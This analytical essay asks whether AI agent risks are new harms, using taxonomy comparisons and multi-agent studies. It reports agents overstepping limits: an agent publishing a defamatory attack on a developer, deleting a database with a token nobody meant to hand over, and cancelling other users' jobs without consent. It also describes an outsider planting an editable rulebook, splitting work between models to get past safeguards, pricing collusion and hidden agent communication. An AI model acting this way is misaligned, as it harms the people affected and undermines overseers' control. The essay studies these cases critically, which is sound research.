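If the operator told the truth, no person wanted Shambaugh attacked, and the operator learned of the post only after it was public. The operator still wronged him through carelessness. The operator gave an agent a blog, let it act on a combative personality, told it not to ask before responding, and kept it running for six days after the attack. Leaving a car on a hill with the brake off is the same sort of wrong. It makes little difference whether the operator wrote the combative lines or the agent added them, since letting software rewrite its own character unsupervised is also careless. If the operator did order the post, this was ordinary defamation with a new tool.

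Carelessness doesn't quite describe what happened to Shambaugh, though. Most careless acts lead to accidents, such as a tile falling off a roof, which convey nothing about the person they hurt. Shambaugh was personally accused of prejudice, with arguments that strangers found convincing, and there may be no accuser who believed the charge and whose mind he could change.

In Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, the physician and bioethicist Adam Schiavi argues that an agent can simulate regret but can't bear punishment or repair the damage. He worries about "responsibility laundering", in which people escape blame by saying the agent did it. The phrase describes well what an operator might try, but it also implies that a person was responsible all along, which supports the view that the wrong is an old one.

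Shambaugh thinks it matters more that nobody could trace the agent to its owner. He contrasts the agent with the news site Ars Technica, which covered his story using quotations that an AI had made up. The site withdrew the article, the reporter apologised, and readers knew whom to be angry with. Nobody could put the same pressure on the agent's owner. But this was largely because the owner chose to stay anonymous, and people have been sending anonymous letters for centuries. After the owner came forward, Shambaugh asked for the agent to be switched off, and its GitHub account became inactive.

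A comment from the agent's own account makes a different argument, that an employer can warn, retrain or dismiss a subordinate, while an operator can do little more than add a note to the agent's instructions. Shambaugh found the comment confused, though he thought it explained the underlying issues well. The comment leaves out that an operator can delete the agent or rewrite its character in a few minutes, which is more power than any employer has. But the operator can't make the agent accountable to Shambaugh.

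The attack is new more in how the harm came about, and in who can be held responsible for it, than in what Shambaugh suffered. The injury and the operator's fault are both familiar. But when one person defames another, whoever wrote the accusation can be held responsible for it. Here the writer was software, which can't be held responsible, and the operator who should be didn't write the accusation. Newspapers are a partial precedent, since they may be held responsible for the letters they print, but each letter was written by a reader who presumably meant it.

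Whether a person directed the attack matters a great deal for classification. A directed attack is misuse that the agent made easier, while an undirected one requires explaining why an agent with a fairly tame configuration attacked someone. Shambaugh himself thinks the distinction matters little, which is mostly right for the target, since the post reads the same either way.

The case also suggests a better test than any of the four. It keeps Maner's idea that an analogy is good if moral judgements carry over from it, but it allows analogies with human conduct and considers the injury and the blame separately. Under this test, a hit-and-run is no longer a special kind of harm, because people judge the injury and the driver much as they would if the driver had used a horse and cart. Compulsive video watching resembles compulsive gambling, and viewers can blame the company that chose to maximise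 their viewing time, much as gamblers can blame a casino. The deletion at PocketOS closely resembles a contractor finding a key that nobody meant to hand over and wrecking the stockroom with it, although a contractor is easier to blame than an agent.

The attack on Shambaugh counts as new because of the problem of whom to blame, but the injury was familiar. Chan and colleagues' best candidate for a new harm, in which people lose power to systems that no group controls, might involve a new injury as well. Its closest analogue is probably a market, which can ruin people without anyone deciding to. Yet markets consist of people making choices, and governments can regulate those people. Without an actual case of this loss of power, it is hard to judge whether the analogy is close enough to make the harm a familiar one.

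Even the conclusion about Shambaugh's case depends on the account of an anonymous operator. Before the operator came forward, Shambaugh had asked to see the history of the agent's personality file, which could show who wrote the line about not standing down. The operator released only one version of the file and no logs of the private messages between operator and agent.

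## What happens when agent risks are mapped onto general lists of AI risk

Mapping agent risks onto a general list of AI risks gives a broader view than a single case, which can't show how often agents cause new kinds of harm. Researchers look for a counterpart on the general list for each category of agent risk, and record a full match, a partial match or no match. The more categories match, the more it seems that agents amplify known harms rather than cause new ones.

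Researchers published several comparisons of agent risks with general lists of AI risk in the summer of 2026, and the results appear to conflict. In one, almost every agent risk fit somewhere on the general lists. In another, the largest general list had no counterpart for the category "Agentic AI". Much of the difference comes from how the lists were built and what counted as a match.

### The AI Risk Repository

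The largest general list is the AI Risk Repository, the MIT database of published risk taxonomies. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, describe how they built it. Their search turned up 17,288 articles. They screened fewer than half of these, using software that learned from their choices which ones to show them next, then read 91 in full and kept 43. Experts' suggestions added 22 more documents by March 2025. Slattery and colleagues copied 1,612 risk categories from the 65 documents into the database, with quotations and page numbers. The Repository has kept growing, to more than 1,700 risks from 74 documents according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*

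One of the Repository's two classifications, the causal one, sorts risks by entity, intent and timing. Slattery and colleagues could apply it to 1,390 of the 1,612 risks.

| Part | Question | Share of risks |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Whose decision or action causes the risk? | AI 41%, humans 39%, other or unclear 20% |
| Intent | Is the outcome one that somebody pursuing a goal would expect? | Intentional 34%, unintentional 35%, other or unclear 31% |
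| Timing | Does the risk occur before or after deployment? | Before 13%, after 62%, other or unclear 25% |

These shares partly reflect how people write about AI, because Slattery and colleagues coded each risk as its original author had worded it. They coded a risk described with a phrase like "the model generates" as caused by AI, even if its author would ultimately blame the developers. "An agent deletes the wrong database" and "a firm gives an agent too much access" could therefore describe the same accident but get different codes.

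The other classification sorts risks by subject, into seven domains and 24 subdomains.

| Domain | Subdomains | Share of risks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups | 15% |
| 2. Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; security vulnerabilities and attacks | 12% |
| 3. Misinformation | False information; pollution of the information ecosystem | 4% |
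| 4. Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation and surveillance; cyberattacks and weapons; fraud and manipulation | 16% |
| 5. Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency | 7% |
| 6. Socioeconomic and environmental harms | Concentration of power; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm | 19% |
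| 7. AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks | 26% |

Slattery and colleagues started from a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks, which had six areas roughly like the first six domains, and changed it wherever risks didn't fit. They added the seventh domain because many of the risks that didn't fit concerned the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems. It is now the largest domain, and it groups unreliable software with machines that seek power and the possible welfare of AI systems.

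Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the Repository doesn't separate "instrumental" risks, such as a poorly trained AI, from "terminal" ones, in which AI causes harm. It also doesn't record the type of harm, such as lost money or deaths. A match with the Repository therefore shows that somebody has already described something similar, but not whether it was a risk source, a failure mode or a harm.

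### Where the Repository puts agents

The Repository's first version came out in August 2024, drawing on 43 documents and listing 23 subdomains, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *MIT AI Risk Repository* (2025). Version 3, from April 2025, had a 24th, on multi-agent risks. The immediate reason seems to have been *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, which Lewis Hammond and colleagues published that year. Slattery and colleagues name it as a paper on the subject that experts suggested to them. The subdomain's definition mentions conflict and collusion, two of the three main failures of agent groups listed in *New Report*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement of the paper.

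This addition carries some weight because Slattery and colleagues changed the Repository's categories when they found risks that didn't fit the existing ones. Risks from groups of agents apparently didn't fit, though they make up only 3% of the Repository's risks and come from 5% of its documents.

But because of the new subdomain, anyone who maps collusion between agents onto the Repository since April 2025 will find a match. The baseline for what counts as a known risk has changed, much as it did at IBM when risks of generative AI became "existing" risks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Updates* (2024) had announced that new documents could change the definitions of risks during 2025.

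Slattery and colleagues' list of AI risks has no subdomain for agents that work alone. They do write that agentic AI "presents new classes of risks", which they link to dangerous capabilities such as recursive self-improvement, in which an AI makes itself more capable. They found only two documents that explored agents in general.

One of the best-known claims that agents pose new risks comes from Anwar and colleagues' *Foundational Challenges*, which the Repository added later, in Version 4 (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *Repository Update*, 2025). An outside copy of the record, PromptRiskDB's *Agentic LLMs Pose Novel Risks*, lists the paper's section on agents as a single entry under "AI possessing dangerous capabilities". It codes the causal entity as AI, the intent as "other" and the timing as after deployment. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the Repository, advises people to prefer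 its own pages to such copies, so this classification could be out of date.

If the copy is right, an entry with "novel risks" in its title went into an existing subdomain that doesn't suit it very well. That subdomain covers capabilities that make mass harm more likely, such as developing weapons or self-replicating. One of Anwar and colleagues' worries is an agent that keeps learning after its safety tests, which could go wrong without any such capability.

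The Repository's rules make such misfits likely, because a single reviewer chooses the most relevant category when a risk could fit several. A count of matches would include this entry, although the category leaves out most of what its source presented as new.

### 8,356 imagined risks

The most ambitious mapping, *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues, 2026), concerns agents at work. It uses 2,078 computer-based tasks from 209 jobs in 20 industries, all taken from O\*NET, a US government database of occupations. For each task, La Malfa and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4o-mini for up to five things that could go wrong if an agent did the task or helped with it.

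The model was prompted to consider three layers: the agent itself, with its goals and surroundings; how people deal with the agent; and the effect on organisations and society. This produced 8,356 scenarios, each with a severity level and a label for whether the agent replaced or assisted the worker.

La Malfa and colleagues then asked 45 workers from ten of the jobs to rate ten scenarios each. On average, the workers rated the scenarios 4.03 out of 5 for plausibility but only 2.96 for originality. A second language model, Gemini 3 Flash, rated the whole collection even higher for plausibility (4.81) and much lower for originality (1.80). The originality scores are the study's most direct measure of novelty, and they suggest that the scenarios were mostly familiar.

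However, the method was likely to give that result, because a language model that lists the risks of agents draws on what people have already written about them. La Malfa and colleagues themselves ask whether there are new kinds of risk that this method would struggle to find.

To ground the list in real events, La Malfa and colleagues added 222 workplace incidents from public databases and 11 failures from an experiment with live agents. They then tried to match all 8,589 cases to Li and colleagues' taxonomy of generative-AI risks, which has 12 categories and is based on 499 reported incidents. GPT-4o-mini matched the scenarios it had written, and people matched the real cases. The team sorted the unmatched cases into themes, then made each theme a new subcategory or, if it fitted no existing category, a new category.

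The resulting taxonomy has 15 categories. The body of the paper does not report what share of cases lacked a match, which would be the most direct evidence of whether the older list could cover agent risks.

### The comparison with ten lists

La Malfa and colleagues also looked for their 15 categories in ten established lists, including the Repository and the paper by Hammond and colleagues. The number of full matches varied widely.

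| Category | Share of the 8,356 scenarios | Lists with a full match |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory outcomes | 4.2% | 9 of 10 |
| Physical risks | 5.6% | 7 of 10 |
| Societal functioning risks | 0.4% | 7 of 10 |
| Psychological and social risks | 4.1% | 6 of 10 |
| Erroneous actions | 30.6% | 2 of 10 |
| Manipulative behaviour | 0.1% | 2 of 10 |
| Operational failures | 8.9% | 0 of 10 |
| Strategic failures | 3.5% | 0 of 10 |

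La Malfa and colleagues conclude that existing lists were not designed for the risks that appear when agents enter a workplace. That is probably true, but it doesn't make the risks new. The four best-matched categories are all harms to people or society, while the two with no full match in any list are harms to organisations. One of the paper's examples is a quality-control agent that stops production by marking every item as defective to maximise its detection score. A badly adjusted sensor could also stop production. General lists of AI risk leave out such losses mainly because they were written to cover what AI does to people and society.

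Some of the ten lists were also unlikely to contain these categories because of their scope or age. One covers speech generators, and another is a guide to AI ethics from 2019. We can learn very little about agents from the fact that a list about synthetic voices omits strategic failures.

At least one general list of AI risks, the Repository, already covered manipulation by an AI system. La Malfa and colleagues mistakenly describe the Repository as built specifically for agentic systems, so they report that only the two agentic lists, the Repository and Hammond and colleagues' paper, fully cover manipulative behaviour.

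Erroneous actions are the most interesting gap because they make up almost a third of the scenarios. Other lists mostly class them as inaccurate output. Yet the most common types in this category are misreading a situation and giving bad advice, both of which a chatbot can also do. In 69% of these scenarios, the agent assists a worker rather than replacing them.

The same is true of 97% of the scenarios in the second-largest category, capability erosion, in which workers lose their skills or stop checking what the agent produces. Together, these assisted cases make up about 42% of the collection. They closely resemble how people already used chatbots, and they fit the view that agents amplify known harms.

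These percentages describe what a small model from 2024 wrote when prompted to think about agents. As La Malfa and colleagues point out, they don't measure how often anything happens in real workplaces. None of the model's scenarios fell under geopolitical and security risks, a category that exists only because of the real incidents.

### Twenty-six workers and three lists

La Malfa and colleagues also tested how well people could use their taxonomy. They recruited 26 workers in software engineering, data science, design, health care and finance, and gave each of them five agent risks to classify, a mixture of generated scenarios and real incidents. Every worker classified the same five risks with three lists, without knowing who had written the lists: the new workplace taxonomy, the generative-AI taxonomy by Li and colleagues, and the Repository's domains. They could also answer that no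 category fit well.

Each list was used for 130 classifications. The paper reports success rates of 97.7% for the workplace taxonomy, which was designed for agents at work, and 96.2% and 96.9% for the two general lists. These rates seem to count the risks that were given any category. If so, the workers placed 127 of the 130 risks with the workplace taxonomy, one or two more than with the general lists.

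This is weaker evidence that agent risks are familiar than it first appears, because 52% of the classifications made with the Repository went into a single domain, "AI system safety, failures and limitations", which La Malfa and colleagues call a catch-all. They left the Repository out of their head-to-head comparison because it looked easy to use even though its categories did not match the risks well.

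The catch-all misses the injury an AI failure might cause. One participant, a family doctor, was classifying a case in which a patient could receive the wrong medicine. The doctor commented that the Repository emphasised the technical failure rather than the danger to the patient, so the doctor could match the case only by how the AI went wrong.

The 52% is twice the share of the Repository's own risks in that domain. The scenarios may have been more about system failures than AI risks usually are, or workers may have picked the vaguest label when no other clearly fit. Results for the separate subdomains would help distinguish these explanations, since the domain covers both unreliable systems and systems that seek power. The test also used a version with 23 subdomains, which presumably had no subdomain for multi-agent risks.

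Workers preferred the new workplace taxonomy to the generative-AI one by 54 comparisons to 30, with 46 ties. They also rated it slightly easier to use, averaging 5.75 out of 7 compared with 5.46. But a list can be easier to use because it has better names for old problems. One engineer, for example, liked the workplace taxonomy because it named the specific result of the misinformation, lower efficiency.

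### A blank cell in the Eticas crosswalk

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) includes a table that compares eight categories of AI risk with 18 laws, standards and other lists. The table marks each pair as a strong match, a weaker match or no match. Bias, privacy and security have strong matches in ten or more of the documents.

"Agentic AI" matches much less well, with five strong matches, two weak ones and 11 blanks. Three of the strong matches are with documents written specifically for agents, and another is with IBM's AI Risk Atlas, which has a section on agents. Galdon Clavell and colleagues conclude that the main rules for AI have a structural gap because they were written before agents came into wide use.

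One of the blank cells, the one for the Repository, is hard to defend. The Eticas category includes "multi-agent integrity", which covers coordination failures, conflicting objectives and failures that cascade through networks of agents. The Repository's multi-agent subdomain also covers conflict and cascading failures, and it was already in Version 4, which Galdon Clavell and colleagues used. Even if the two categories differ in scope, the table has a mark for weaker matches that could have been used here.

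Galdon Clavell and colleagues write that only lists from 2025 or later cover agents directly, but their table also shows a strong match with AIR 2024, a list of risks drawn from government rules and company policies. At least one older general list therefore has something close to their category.

Part of the explanation may be a policy they call "named gaps over weak matches". They would rather tell an auditor that a list doesn't cover something than claim a match that proves wrong on inspection. This is sensible for an auditor, because a false match could mean that nobody tests for the risk. But it biases the result towards gaps when the question is whether a risk is new.

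Eticas also sells AI audits, so it benefits if existing rules appear to miss the risks of agents. It discloses this interest in the paper. The table may still be right, but Eticas's own auditors did the matching by hand and call it tentative. A second mapping by people with no stake in the result would show how many of the 11 blanks are real gaps.

### What IBM's developers worried about

Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, started from people who build agents. They interviewed 35 IBM developers about the risks of their own products and compared the answers with IBM's AI Risk Atlas. They identified ten agent risks, of which the Atlas did not fully capture three:

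- **Policy violation**, which eight developers raised, means that an agent breaks the rules it has been given. One developer said that the constraints on the agent "are not really constraints".
- **Compounding errors**, which seven raised, are mistakes that build up as work passes between the parts of a system. A developer whose product used several agents described each one as another point of failure.
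- **Compounding latency**, which four raised, means that every extra tool or step can make the system slower.

None of these is clearly a new harm. Lee and colleagues write that errors in generative AI are not new and that developers thought agents made them more frequent and intense, which is amplification. Latency is usually a nuisance, and software has had it for decades.

Policy violation is the strongest candidate for a new failure mode. Conventional software often enforces access rules in code, but developers typically give agents rules in ordinary language, which the agents may not follow. The harm still depends on which rule the agent breaks. A partial match with IBM's entry on misaligned actions seems about right.

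The seven risks that did match are not very strong evidence for the other side. Before the interviews, Lee and colleagues gave the developers a questionnaire that asked how relevant the Atlas's own agent risks were to their products. They also took the risks for a ranking exercise from the answers. People who have just read a list of risks are likely to use its terms to describe their worries.

The interviews were also unlikely to reveal new harms to society, because developers concentrated on whether their products worked and paid less attention to wider effects such as job losses. They can report from experience that an agent is slow or unreliable, but may never hear about someone who lost a job because of it.

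### One deletion on several lists

The example of the booking firm's lost records shows how much the choice of category matters. The table below lists five versions of the accident, each classified by hand using the Repository's published definitions.

| What happens | Best subdomain | Others that could fit | Entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot writes the wrong command, and the administrator runs it unread | Overreliance and unsafe use | Lack of capability or robustness | Human |
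| The firm's agent mistakes the live database for the test copy | Lack of capability or robustness | Loss of human agency | AI |
| An agent finds an access token in an unrelated file and deletes a database with it, as at PocketOS | Lack of capability or robustness | AI pursuing its own goals; security vulnerabilities | AI |
| An attacker plants an instruction to delete the records | Security vulnerabilities and attacks | Cyberattacks and weapons | Human |
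| One agent deletes the records after another wrongly reports that it has made a backup | Multi-agent risks | Lack of capability or robustness | AI |

Customer records are lost in all five cases, but the cases fall into four different subdomains because the Repository sorts accidents like these mostly by how they happened. Moving from the chatbot to the agent changes the subdomain and the entity while the harm stays the same, so a change of category is not reliable evidence of a new harm.

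The second and third rows show the opposite problem. Confusing two databases is an ordinary mistake and using a token that nobody meant to hand over is a stranger one, yet both fit best under "lack of capability or robustness". That subdomain would also include a translation program that garbles a sentence, so sharing a subdomain doesn't show that two failures are alike.

Other lists have different categories for such incidents. In La Malfa and colleagues' taxonomy, the deletion could be an erroneous action, an operational failure or a financial loss, depending on whether one looks at the cause or the consequences. Lee and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which security staff caught an IT agent trying to find and delete the root folder, which contains everything else on a computer. They classify it as an attack on an agent's resources, although the developer's account includes no attacker.

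The deletion would go under "Agentic AI" in the Eticas taxonomy. Galdon Clavell and colleagues explain why the category is distinctive with the example of an agent that has deletion access and over-interprets an instruction. That example fits easily into the Repository, although they left the Repository's cell blank.

### What a match or a gap is worth

Matching an agent risk to an entry on a general list suggests that the risk is familiar only if a new risk would be unlikely to match. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a list contains 1,000 agent risks, of which 200 are new and 800 are already known from other AI. Researchers try to find out which are which by mapping all of them onto a general list. The result depends heavily on their matching method.

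| Way of matching | New risks that match | Known risks that match | New risks among the matches | New risks among the gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose, with broad categories | 190 of 200 | 784 of 800 | 20% | 38% |
| Moderate | 60 of 200 | 720 of 800 | 8% | 64% |
| Strict, with categories of the same scope | 20 of 200 | 400 of 800 | 5% | 31% |

With loose matching, 974 of the 1,000 risks fit a category on the general list. A fifth of those matched risks are new, the same proportion as among all 1,000, so researchers learn almost nothing from a match about whether a risk is new, and they can't conclude that 97% of agent risks are old. A category called "other" would be the extreme case, because every risk would match it.

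The test with 26 workers probably comes closest to the first row. Its success rates were also around 97%, and half of the Repository's matches were in one domain. This means only that workers would probably have found a category for the risks whether or not they were new.

Strict matching has the opposite weakness. It leaves 580 gaps in the example, but 400 of them are known risks that the general list describes in broader terms or divides up differently. Someone who counted every gap as a new risk could wrongly conclude that most agent risks are new. The moderate approach does best in this example, but more than a third of its gaps are also known risks.

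A more detailed taxonomy can produce such gaps even when the harms themselves haven't changed. A financial analyst in La Malfa and colleagues' test complained that the generative-AI taxonomy's category "Financial & Business" covered lost productivity only indirectly. The workplace taxonomy has separate categories for operational failures, financial losses, reputational risks and strategic failures. Under a strict rule, splitting one broad category into four can create four gaps, although companies suffered all four kinds of loss long before they had AI agents.

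Galdon Clavell and colleagues avoid some of this by keeping a risk separate from its mechanisms, the ways it comes about. They treat leaks of sensitive information as one risk with four mechanisms. A model may reveal what somebody typed into it, repeat private data from its training, mix up the data of different customers, or give away its hidden instructions. Another author might list these as four risks. If agents added a fifth mechanism, that author would add a fifth risk, while the Eticas list would still have one.

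### Fixing the rules in advance

A fair mapping test would set its rules, including the date of the general list, before anyone saw the results. The current Repository contains several documents about agents, so an agent risk may match an entry that itself came from a list of agent risks. Using the August 2024 version would reduce that problem. To compare agent risks with those of ordinary software or human staff, researchers would also need records of software accidents and workplace misconduct.

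They would also have to match sources with sources, failure modes with failure modes and harms with harms. The Repository doesn't separate these three, so someone would have to divide up its entries first.

Written rules should define full and partial matches, and matches with catch-all categories should be counted separately. At least two people should do the matching independently, without knowing which risks came from lists about agents, and report how often they agreed. A single reviewer coded each risk in the Repository, so it's hard to know how many another reviewer would have put in a different category.

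The test would also need controls. Familiar chatbot risks should match existing subdomains, and if many don't, the rules are too strict. To check whether the rules are too loose, researchers could take the risks from groups of agents that led to the Repository's 24th subdomain and map them onto the earlier version, which had only 23. If people readily placed those risks in the old subdomains, the test would be too loose to detect even novelty that had already led to a new subdomain.

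Mapping in both directions would help too, because a one-way table can't show what is missing from the list it starts with. Galdon Clavell and colleagues checked their own taxonomy against the 12 risk areas in the US standards agency's profile for generative AI. Seven were directly covered, four were partly covered, and one, intellectual property, was missing. The same check on a list of agent risks would show which general harms the list leaves out, and so whether it gives a fair picture of what agents do.

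Finally, researchers should state beforehand what result would count in favour of new harms. One reasonable rule would be that neither person doing the mapping can find even a partial match for the harm itself, ignoring catch-all categories. A harm that met this standard would still be only a candidate, because general lists of AI risk also leave out harms much older than AI, such as stopped production lines. Somebody would have to check each candidate against what people and machines had done before.

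## Whether groups of agents cause harms that single agents cannot

Interaction between agents is often presented as the clearest source of new harm, and it is the only agent risk for which the AI Risk Repository added a subdomain. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for this view in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, writing that groups of advanced agents pose "novel risks", distinct from those of single agents and of less advanced technology.

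A group of agents can cause harm that none of its members would cause alone, without that harm being of a new kind. Suppose a booking firm has one agent selling hotel rooms on its website and another selling them to travel agencies, and both pass every test. Then a guest cancels, both agents sell the room, and two families arrive with reservations for it. Neither agent would have double-booked the room by itself, but the harm is familiar, because hotels also double-booked rooms when human clerks shared a ledger.

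An experiment that compares a group of agents with a single agent can support the claim that groups cause harms single agents cannot. To support the further claim that these harms are new in kind, someone would also have to compare the group with people or older software.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort group failures by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate:

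- **Miscoordination** means that agents share a goal but act in incompatible ways. In one test, language models decided how cars should make way for an emergency vehicle. The researchers trained one model on American rules, which say to pull over to the right, and another on Indian rules, which say left. The pair blocked the road in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with two of 40 for models without this training.
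- **Conflict** means that agents with different goals reach a result that could have been better for one of them without being worse for another. For example, an assistant might reserve a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later.
- **Collusion** means that agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as when rival hotels' pricing agents keep room rates high.

"Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" also describes seven risk factors that can lead to these failures. Agents may know different things (information asymmetries) or pass errors along a network (network effects). Training and competition may favour aggressive or deceptive agents (selection pressures), and agents that adapt to one another may enter feedback loops (destabilising dynamics). Agents may be unable to make believable promises, or may be able to make believable threats (commitment and trust).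 A group may acquire abilities or goals that no member has (emergent agency), and it gives attackers more ways in (multi-agent security).

Testing each agent alone could miss these harms. Both driving models followed the rules they had learned, so each would have passed a test in its own country. Agents' abilities can also combine. Hammond and colleagues cite a study by Jones and colleagues that paired a capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker model without them. Individual models produced vulnerable code on request less than 3% of the time, but a person who divided the work between the two succeeded 43% of the time. This is good evidence for group-level harm, though someone with bad intentions still had to direct the models.

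Another of their examples is less convincing. GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles, and the share of factual questions it could answer from the text fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. One model did all the rewriting, so the loss may come from the number of rewrites rather than the number of agents.

Hammond and colleagues list only risks that could not arise in essentially the same way with one AI system. These risks are not necessarily new. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that their risk factors "are not specific to AI systems" and also affect people and companies, although they expect the examples and remedies to differ for AI.

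### One coder or a team of nine

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked a single agent, and separately a team running on the same model, to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the team, a manager divided the work among eight coders, who could not message one another. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and any missed case was fatal.

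No program could both catch 95% of sepsis cases and stay within the budget. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Catching 95% of them means treating at least 27 people, which brings the average cost to $1,445. Staying within the budget means treating at most 14, so at least half of the sepsis patients would die. The experiment measured how each program traded lives against money.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's programs caught sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's programs did, which is 16 or 17 more deaths among the 28 patients. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about one point for Sonnet 4.6 and five for Opus 4.1.

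The order reversed on a second job, in which a news recommender had to balance page views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer could not have predicted how a team would do on one job from how the model behaved alone, or even from how a team of its copies did on the other job.

Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which everyone leaves a problem to somebody else. They had a language model read the transcripts and record what the agents did. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished sepsis program, to notice that it was missing patients, or to try to fix it when they did notice. Adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the single agent's average advantage from 24 points to four.

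This adjustment can't prove that the behaviours caused the gap, since some other feature of teams might have caused both. On the recommender, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. The researchers got more direct evidence by changing how the team worked. They made one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any file, and had the manager write a safety specification. Together, these changes brought the sepsis teams back to the single agent's level. Group chat and having agents review each other's work did not reliably help.

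The sepsis result supports a weaker version of the group-level claim, that groups of agents can increase a harm single agents can also cause. Teams let patients die whose sepsis a single agent would have caught, but single agents' programs could miss patients too, and missed diagnoses are much older than AI. All five models were versions of Claude, and teams built on other companies' models may behave differently.

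### One agent for everyone or one each

Unlike agents on a team, which work for the same employer, the agents in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) serve users who want different things from a shared resource. Across 77 scenarios and up to five models, the paper compares a single coordinator serving everyone with a group in which each person has their own agent. The table shows the results in three settings where the separate agents could message one another. Each cell gives the figure for Claude Opus 5 first, then Claude Sonnet 5.

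| Setting and measure of success | One coordinator | Separate agents | Separate agents with the best remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers share a budget for AI use (share of the best possible value) | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% | Above the coordinator with four or eight users |
| Programmers share a queue for releasing code (share of the best possible value) | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% | 97%, 97% |
| Urgent patients need places at a full clinic (patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked) | 84%, 74% | 71%, 65% | 95%, 92% |

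The causes varied. With the shared budget, many agents did nothing. As groups grew from 4 to 16 users, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent, which Opus 5 agents never did. Groups usually got more value out of the budget in runs with such interference, though it could hurt the researchers whose jobs were cut.

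In a fourth setting, agents placed group food orders and booked trips. The coordinator honoured one member's special request about twice as often as the separate agents did. Some of these requests mattered for safety, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The request had nearly always been sent to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent checked out before receiving it. Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed cases and blocked agents from checking out before they read their messages. Opus 5 agents then honoured the request 73% of the time, compared with 46% in a rerun without the block.

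These comparisons vary access to information as well as the number of agents. The coordinator sees every request in one place, while separate agents have to pass information on, which explains some of the gap. Communication didn't always help, since Opus 5 agents at the clinic did better when they couldn't message one another. With the remedies, the groups did better than a coordinator without them, which suggests that the losses come largely from poor organisation. Most of the harms resemble those that arise when many anxious families call a hospital receptionist at once.

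### Six agents in a live laboratory

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger claim to novelty. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make a small set of agents fail. The agents had email, chat accounts and their own computers. According to the paper, "qualitatively new failure modes emerge" when agents interact, and some of the resulting situations have "no single-agent analog".

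An agent called Flux mistook its own earlier messages in a shared channel for posts by a second copy of itself. It began publishing its source code to compare itself with the supposed copy, and took about six minutes to sort out the confusion. In another case, an outsider persuaded an agent to adopt a rulebook that the outsider could secretly edit. The agent then shared the rulebook with another agent without being asked.

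In a third case, an owner thought two agents were stuck in an endless conversation and shut one down, but a person had been prompting them every few messages. The researchers then tried to create a real loop by telling two agents to keep answering each other. That exchange went on for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel. Simpler software can loop this way too, as when two out-of-office replies answer each other indefinitely.

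Being in a group sometimes made the agents safer. One agent warned another that a researcher's requests looked like manipulation, and the other became more careful. In another case, two agents correctly rejected an email claiming that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts. But both checked the claim by asking their owner through an account that the email said was compromised, so their agreement made them more confident without giving them any more evidence.

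These are case studies, and the researchers did not test single agents in the same situations. Flux might have made the same mistake in a channel full of people, because it misread its own messages. A situation with no single-agent equivalent may still have a human one. People pass on chain letters and rumours without checking who started them, and the damage from Flux's confusion would have been an ordinary leak of source code.

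### Cartels, crashes and bystanders

Critics can find a precedent for each type of group failure, and Hammond and colleagues themselves supply one for collusion. German petrol stations began to adopt pricing software widely in 2017. A study by Assad and colleagues found that adoption raised profit margins by 28% in markets with two competitors, and by 9% in non-monopoly markets overall. The results strongly suggest that the programs had adapted to keep prices high. These programs were far simpler than today's agents, and station owners did not need to contact their rivals, but drivers still overpaid, as the customers of a cartel do.

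The 2010 flash crash in US shares is a precedent for feedback loops, although researchers later concluded that high-speed trading programs contributed to the fall but did not start it.

Srinivasan and colleagues note that people also fail when they share responsibility. They cite a 1968 experiment by the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané, in which participants were slower to get help for someone who seemed to be having a seizure if they believed others could hear it too. They also cite research on the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Judgements about blame carry over well from human groups to groups of agents. If nine human programmers had written the sepsis program and nobody had checked whether it missed patients, people would blame whoever organised the team, and they can do the same when the programmers are agents.

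None of the three experiments with agents included a group of people doing the same work, so it is unclear whether nine agents shirk responsibility more or less than nine programmers would.

### Copying, speed and hidden communication

Defenders of the novelty claim reply that agents differ from human groups in ways that could make these failures much worse. Hammond and colleagues point out that software is easy to copy, so networks of agents may be very large, and many of their members may share the same flaws. Agents can also act faster than people can intervene and may communicate in ways people can't detect.

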